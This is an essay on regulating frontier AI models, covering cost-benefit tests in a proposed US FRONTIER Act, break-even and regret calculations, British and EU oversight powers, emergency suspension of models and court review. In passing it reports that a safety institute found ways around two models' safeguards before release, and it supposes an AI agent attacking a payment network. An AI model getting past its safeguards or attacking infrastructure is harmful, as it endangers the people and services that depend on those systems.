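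An authority can also weigh benefits against risks directly. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly do this when deciding what level of risk is acceptable in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. Fixed limits often come from such a comparison, which officials made once to avoid repeating it for every reactor or medicine.

### The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits

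Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that would create licensed assessors, a developer's safeguards for a model would be adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings benefits of $60 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 trillion loss. The expected loss is $20 billion a year, less than the benefits, so the model passes the bill's test. But if American companies and customers receive $54 billion of the benefits while half the loss would fall on other countries, those countries gain $6 billion a year and face an expected loss of $10 billion. They would be better off without the model. The test doesn't require assessors to check who gains and who bears the risk. The same problem can arise within a country, between a developer's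 shareholders and people who have never used its model.

The victims also couldn't recover their money from a careless assessor. The bill would make licensed assessors immune from lawsuits over catastrophic losses, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

The bill doesn't restrict which benefits count in the comparison, but its narrow definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most job losses and ordinary outages. If a company used a model to replace 1,000 clerks, an assessor could count the savings as a benefit without counting the lost wages as a risk.

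The test also compares totals, so a model can pass even if a cheap improvement would make it much safer. In the invented case, a $50 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion a year. The model passes without this safeguard, but the British principle would require the developer to add it.

There is a good argument for a test of this kind. A regulator that looked only at risk would tend to reject useful models, because the public notices a disaster more readily than a medicine nobody discovered. But the result would depend heavily on how assessors value benefits that haven't happened yet. Each assessor would propose its own methods when applying for a licence, so two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same model, both with the Commerce Department's approval. Publishing the benefits and the expected losses separately for each main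 group would make such differences much easier to see.

### A break-even case, and a different answer

An authority that can't agree on a probability can first work out how high it would have to be to justify a measure. Suppose a safeguard costs £0.3 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a £50 billion loss. If that chance is *p*, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of:

0.5 × *p* × £50 billion = £25 billion × *p*

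This equals the cost of £0.3 billion when *p* is 1.2%, so the safeguard pays for itself if the yearly chance is higher than that. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 3% or 10% don't need to settle the question before deciding, because the safeguard is worth buying at either figure.

The break-even point depends on the other assumptions. It rises to 3% if the loss would be £20 billion instead of £50 billion, or to 2.4% if the safeguard reduces the chance by only a quarter.

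The calculation is less helpful when the plausible estimates lie on both sides of 1.2%. Suppose the assessors' best estimate is 1%, but they think the true chance could be anywhere from 0.2% to 4%. At 1%, the authority shouldn't buy the safeguard, because it would spend £0.3 billion to prevent an expected loss of £0.25 billion.

Another approach is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one the authority could have chosen had it known the true chance.

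| True yearly chance | Expected loss prevented | Regret from buying | Regret from not buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | £0.05 billion | £0.25 billion | None |
| 1% | £0.25 billion | £0.05 billion | None |
| 4% | £1 billion | None | £0.70 billion |

An authority that buys the safeguard could regret it by at most £0.25 billion a year, compared with £0.70 billion for one that doesn't. Minimising the worst regret therefore means buying the safeguard, even though not buying it is the better choice on the best estimate.

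The regret rule suits decisions in which nobody trusts the best estimate, but it depends entirely on the ends of the range. If the assessors lowered the top of the range from 4% to 2%, the worst regret from not buying would fall to £0.20 billion, and under the rule the authority would not buy the safeguard. A minister who wanted a particular answer could get it by asking for a more or less pessimistic extreme. The authority should therefore settle its method for setting the range before it does the calculation, and publish both answers when they differ.

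The authority also has to compare regrets at each probability of a disaster, not after each possible event. After a disaster that the safeguard would have prevented, the regret from not having the safeguard would be £49.7 billion. If the authority used that figure, it would pay up to £25 billion a year for the safeguard, even if the chance of a disaster were one in a billion.

### What Britain could gain, and what it can't stop

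Comparing costs and benefits requires figures for both. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gives some for the benefits. It cites estimates by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. The committee converts this into up to £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

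Both amounts come from the top of the range. On the same assumptions, the bottom of the range would give about £12 billion a year and an economy about £120 billion larger after ten years. An official who counted only the higher figures as benefits would be comparing the best case for growth with something closer to an average case for harm.

The conversion also assumes that total hours worked stay the same. Labour productivity is output per hour, so if it rises by 1.3% in a year while layoffs cut total hours by 1%, output grows by only about 0.3%. Rapid job losses could therefore reduce the benefit as well as add to the harm.

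These estimates also cover AI as a whole, and a regulator seldom has to decide whether to allow AI at all. Suppose one model accounts for a tenth of the £38 billion, and the regulator is considering a three-month suspension. The country would give up at most about £1 billion, and less if customers could switch to another model. The suspension would be worth that cost if it lowered the chance of a £50 billion loss by about two percentage points.

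The committee argues that people and businesses won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it, so safeguards could increase the benefits. This is plausible, particularly after a serious incident, but the committee doesn't estimate how much growth a given safeguard would protect. Until someone does, an assessor should leave this effect out of the calculation.

Britain isn't yet well equipped to use such calculations. The committee identified ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including a lack of risk thresholds, definitions of acceptable harm, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. It praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. If the institute and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe, the current arrangements don't guarantee that anyone will act.

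This may already have happened. In a House of Lords exchange in June, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their public launch, and that the company went ahead with the release. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both. The exchange doesn't show how serious the remaining weaknesses were at launch, but under a voluntary system that was for the developer to judge.

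The government has since moved closer to the committee's position, without adopting all of it. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement on four principles, including human control and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the prime minister had taken up many of the principles in its report. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered to help them with testing, but his announcement didn't include a power to stop a model.

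Burnham also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten the rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures would make the economy less vulnerable to AI-assisted attacks, but they wouldn't let the government restrict the models used in those attacks.

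### Matching the power to the finding

A regulator's response should depend on how strong the evidence is, how quickly harm could occur, and how easily officials could undo the measure if they were wrong. The table lists the main powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | A finding that would justify it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | A growing danger with no agreed remedy | In force; the ESRB used it in July 2026 |
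| Supervisory demand to firms | Banks patch too slowly or have no tested backup | In force; the ECB wrote to 110 banks in July 2026 |
| Designation of a critical supplier | Many firms would fail together if one supplier did | EU: in force, with 19 suppliers named in November 2025. UK: in force since January 2025, with none named a year later |
| AI Act information requests and restrictions | A model may pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense | Enforceable since August 2026 |
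| Emergency suspension | A model is about to cause a catastrophe | Proposed in the United States |

Fairly weak evidence can justify warnings and supervisory demands, because a bank that tests its backups unnecessarily loses only some time and money. But these measures apply to the bank, not to the company whose model it uses.

European overseers can get around this by designating suppliers as critical. They can then inspect those suppliers, make recommendations to them, and fine them up to 1% of their average daily worldwide turnover for each day they withhold information. They can't force a supplier to follow a recommendation, but as a last resort a national supervisor can order banks to suspend their use of the service, which gives the supplier a strong commercial reason to cooperate. The first list of designated suppliers included no specialist AI developers, so these powers don't yet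 apply to them.

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and financial regulators can then set rules for them and give them directions. The Treasury designated none in the first year it had this power. A designation takes months of preparation, so an authority that waits for a crisis to show which suppliers are critical will have to manage that crisis before the designation is in place.

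The AI Act gives the European Commission power over developers in any sector. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence of how quickly it would act or how a foreign developer would respond.

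### Stopping a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the US commerce secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to state the danger, the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and would normally also cover versions of the model modified by further training.

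Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would have a federal judge decide whether to suspend a model, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to suspend the model. Other federal bodies couldn't suspend models under the framework.

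Both proposals use the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the state laws. Neither has been enacted.

Requiring a judge's approval protects a developer from a minister who wants to punish it for political reasons, and a company that could lose billions in revenue can fairly ask for that protection. The requirement is harder to justify when an AI agent is already attacking a payment network. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but the department would first have to find evidence that a judge could understand. A compromise would let the department suspend a model for a few days on its own and require a judge to approve any longer suspension.

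A suspension can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Payroll companies that calculate tax with the suspended model would face the same problem as in an outage, even without an attack. The FRONTIER Act would allow partial restrictions, which could stop a model from writing software exploits while payroll companies kept using it. An authority can only design such an order if it already knows who depends on the model and for what, so it needs to collect this information before any emergency.

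Most findings won't be emergencies. Under the bill, a developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to an assessor's recommendations, and the assessor would then have seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. The bill leaves the question of when a correction becomes compulsory to later regulations. Those regulations could matter more than the power to suspend, because they would apply to serious weaknesses that are not yet about to cause a disaster.

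### Triggers fixed in advance

Officials who have to debate each response from the beginning will often respond late. They can save time by agreeing in advance which measurements will lead to which actions. For example, a central bank could announce that once more than 30% of card payments depend on one AI model, every bank that uses it has six months to demonstrate a working backup.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system of triggers modelled on Basel III, the international rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Developers of riskier models would have to do more testing, pay for more independent audits, and accept tighter limits on what the models can do. The proposal covers only models that developers use inside their own companies, though Mehta regards extending it to released models as a natural next step.

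The first of Mehta's three measures estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the effective computing power used in training by the model's autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model took 10^27 operations to train and has an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.05. Its score is 4 × 10^25. If the developer connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.5, the score rises tenfold and the developer has to strengthen its safeguards, although the model hasn't changed. Reach is similar to exposure, which makes this score more relevant to an economic regulator than computing power alone.

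The second measure counts the hours experts have spent testing the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with better access. A thousand hours by a fully independent tester count as 1,000 if the tester can examine the model's inner workings, but as 200 if the tester can use only its ordinary interface. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely when someone tries to make it misbehave.

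Requirements would normally follow recent trends, over periods of weeks to a few quarters. They would tighten when capabilities across the industry grew unusually fast and relax when progress slowed. If a model passed a threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities, requirements would tighten immediately. A public index would show how fast capabilities were growing, and officials would have to explain their response to it but could still use their judgement. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is the kind of change that should affect the index.

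Mehta identifies seven ways the system could fail. Industry could capture the regulator, or the government could misuse the regulator's information to pressure companies. Compliance costs could shut out small developers, some countries might not take part, and strict rules could slow useful research or push it into secrecy. Developers might also hurry to pass a milestone before requirements tighten, or improve their scores without making their models safer.

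Banks have chosen favourable assumptions when calculating the riskiness of their own assets. Under the latest Basel rules, the figure a bank uses can't be lower than 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. If the standard method gives £100 billion and the bank's model gives £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. Mehta suggests using standard tables to score autonomy and reach, and publishing both the developer's score and the standard one.

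A deeper problem with the comparison to banks is that testing hours, unlike capital, can't absorb losses. A bank with more capital can survive a larger shock even if its managers misjudged the risk. If a developer's tests miss a fault that stops wage payments, the hours spent on testing can't cover those wages. Mehta acknowledges related limits, including that AI has no equivalent of a central bank's emergency lending, and that the measures could give false reassurance by looking more rigorous than they are. Mehta proposes treating the measures as estimates and testing them in pilot exercises. The weights for access are still placeholders.

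Simpler triggers seem a better place to start, such as the number of banks that rely on one model, the number of days they could manage without it, and the date of their last recovery test. These describe the economy directly, and a supervisor can check them.

### What a court would look for

A company that faces expensive requirements may challenge them in court, so an assessment has to persuade a judge as well as a minister. In December 2014 the US Financial Stability Oversight Council designated the insurer MetLife as a threat to financial stability, which placed it under Federal Reserve supervision. MetLife sued, and in *MetLife v. FSOC* (2016) Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation.

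Collyer found that the council had departed from its own published guidance without admitting it. The guidance committed the council to considering how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, but the council assumed that MetLife would. The council also described how MetLife's collapse could hurt other companies without estimating their losses, and it refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. Collyer held that the council couldn't decide whether regulation was appropriate while ignoring its costs, particularly since those costs might weaken the company.

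The decision has limits as a precedent. The government dropped its appeal in 2018, so no higher court ruled on the reasoning, and other courts might have disagreed with it. Critics can fairly object that a macroprudential power is meant to be used before anyone can show that a company is likely to fail. The council has also changed its policy repeatedly. It adopted cost-benefit analysis in 2019 and abandoned it in 2023, and Mehta reports that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse the 2023 changes.

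British and European judges apply different tests, but they too can cancel a measure if officials ignored something relevant or went further than necessary. An assessment that might lead to a designation or restriction should therefore record:

- the published criteria, with reasons for any departure from them
- how likely the harm is or, if nobody can estimate that, why the authority should act anyway
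- who would lose money or services, how much, and under which assumptions
- what the measure would cost the developer and its customers, including any new risks it creates
- which weaker measures the authority considered, and why they wouldn't be enough

The ESRB's analysis of frontier AI would satisfy few of the items on this list, because it gives neither a probability nor an estimate of losses. That is acceptable in a warning, which is not binding, but it would be a serious defect if an American authority relied on similar analysis to designate an AI developer against its will.

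### Existing regulators or a central body

Financial authorities hold most of the powers already in use. The British government has generally preferred to rely on existing regulators in each sector. Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in April 2026 that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use".

There are good reasons to rely on sector regulators rather than a new body. The same model can be harmless in a bookshop and dangerous in a hospital, and a health regulator knows which hospital tasks can't be delayed. Sector regulators can also act under existing laws, while a new body would need legislation, staff and several years to become effective, and would compete with those regulators for the few experts available.

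Parliamentary critics see gaps between the regulators. In June, Lord Holmes pressed ministers on the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Hansard, 2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". It also objected that developers can pass liability to the companies that use their models, even when those companies can't identify or prevent the problem. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator able to enforce the rules. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, but its criticism also applies to a shared model that could fail in several sectors at once.

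Separate regulators can each make a sensible decision and still reach a bad result together. Suppose the £50 billion loss in the break-even case has a yearly chance of 2% and would fall equally on five sectors, each with its own regulator. The safeguard still costs £0.3 billion and would halve that chance. Each regulator counts only the £10 billion loss in its own sector, where the safeguard would prevent an expected loss of £0.1 billion a year. All five therefore decline to pay for it, even though it would prevent an expected loss of £0.5 billion a year across the five sectors, which is more than it costs.

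Coordination could solve this without a single regulator for everything. Sector regulators could still decide what a bank or hospital must do to use AI safely. A central body would keep the map of common dependencies, set acceptance criteria for risks that cross sectors, and deal with developers. The new Cabinet committee could settle disagreements between ministers, but it would be a poor substitute for a central body, because politicians with many other duties can't maintain a register of thousands of suppliers.

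A central body would also have more power to abuse. Mehta warns that a coordinator could use safety reports for surveillance or to punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. Mehta's remedies include legal limits on how officials may use the information, judicial review, and an expiry date after which the powers lapse unless the legislature renews them. For an economic regulator, the limits on use probably matter most. A developer that expects the trade ministry to read its customer list will disclose as little as it can, and the map will lack the dependencies it was meant to show.
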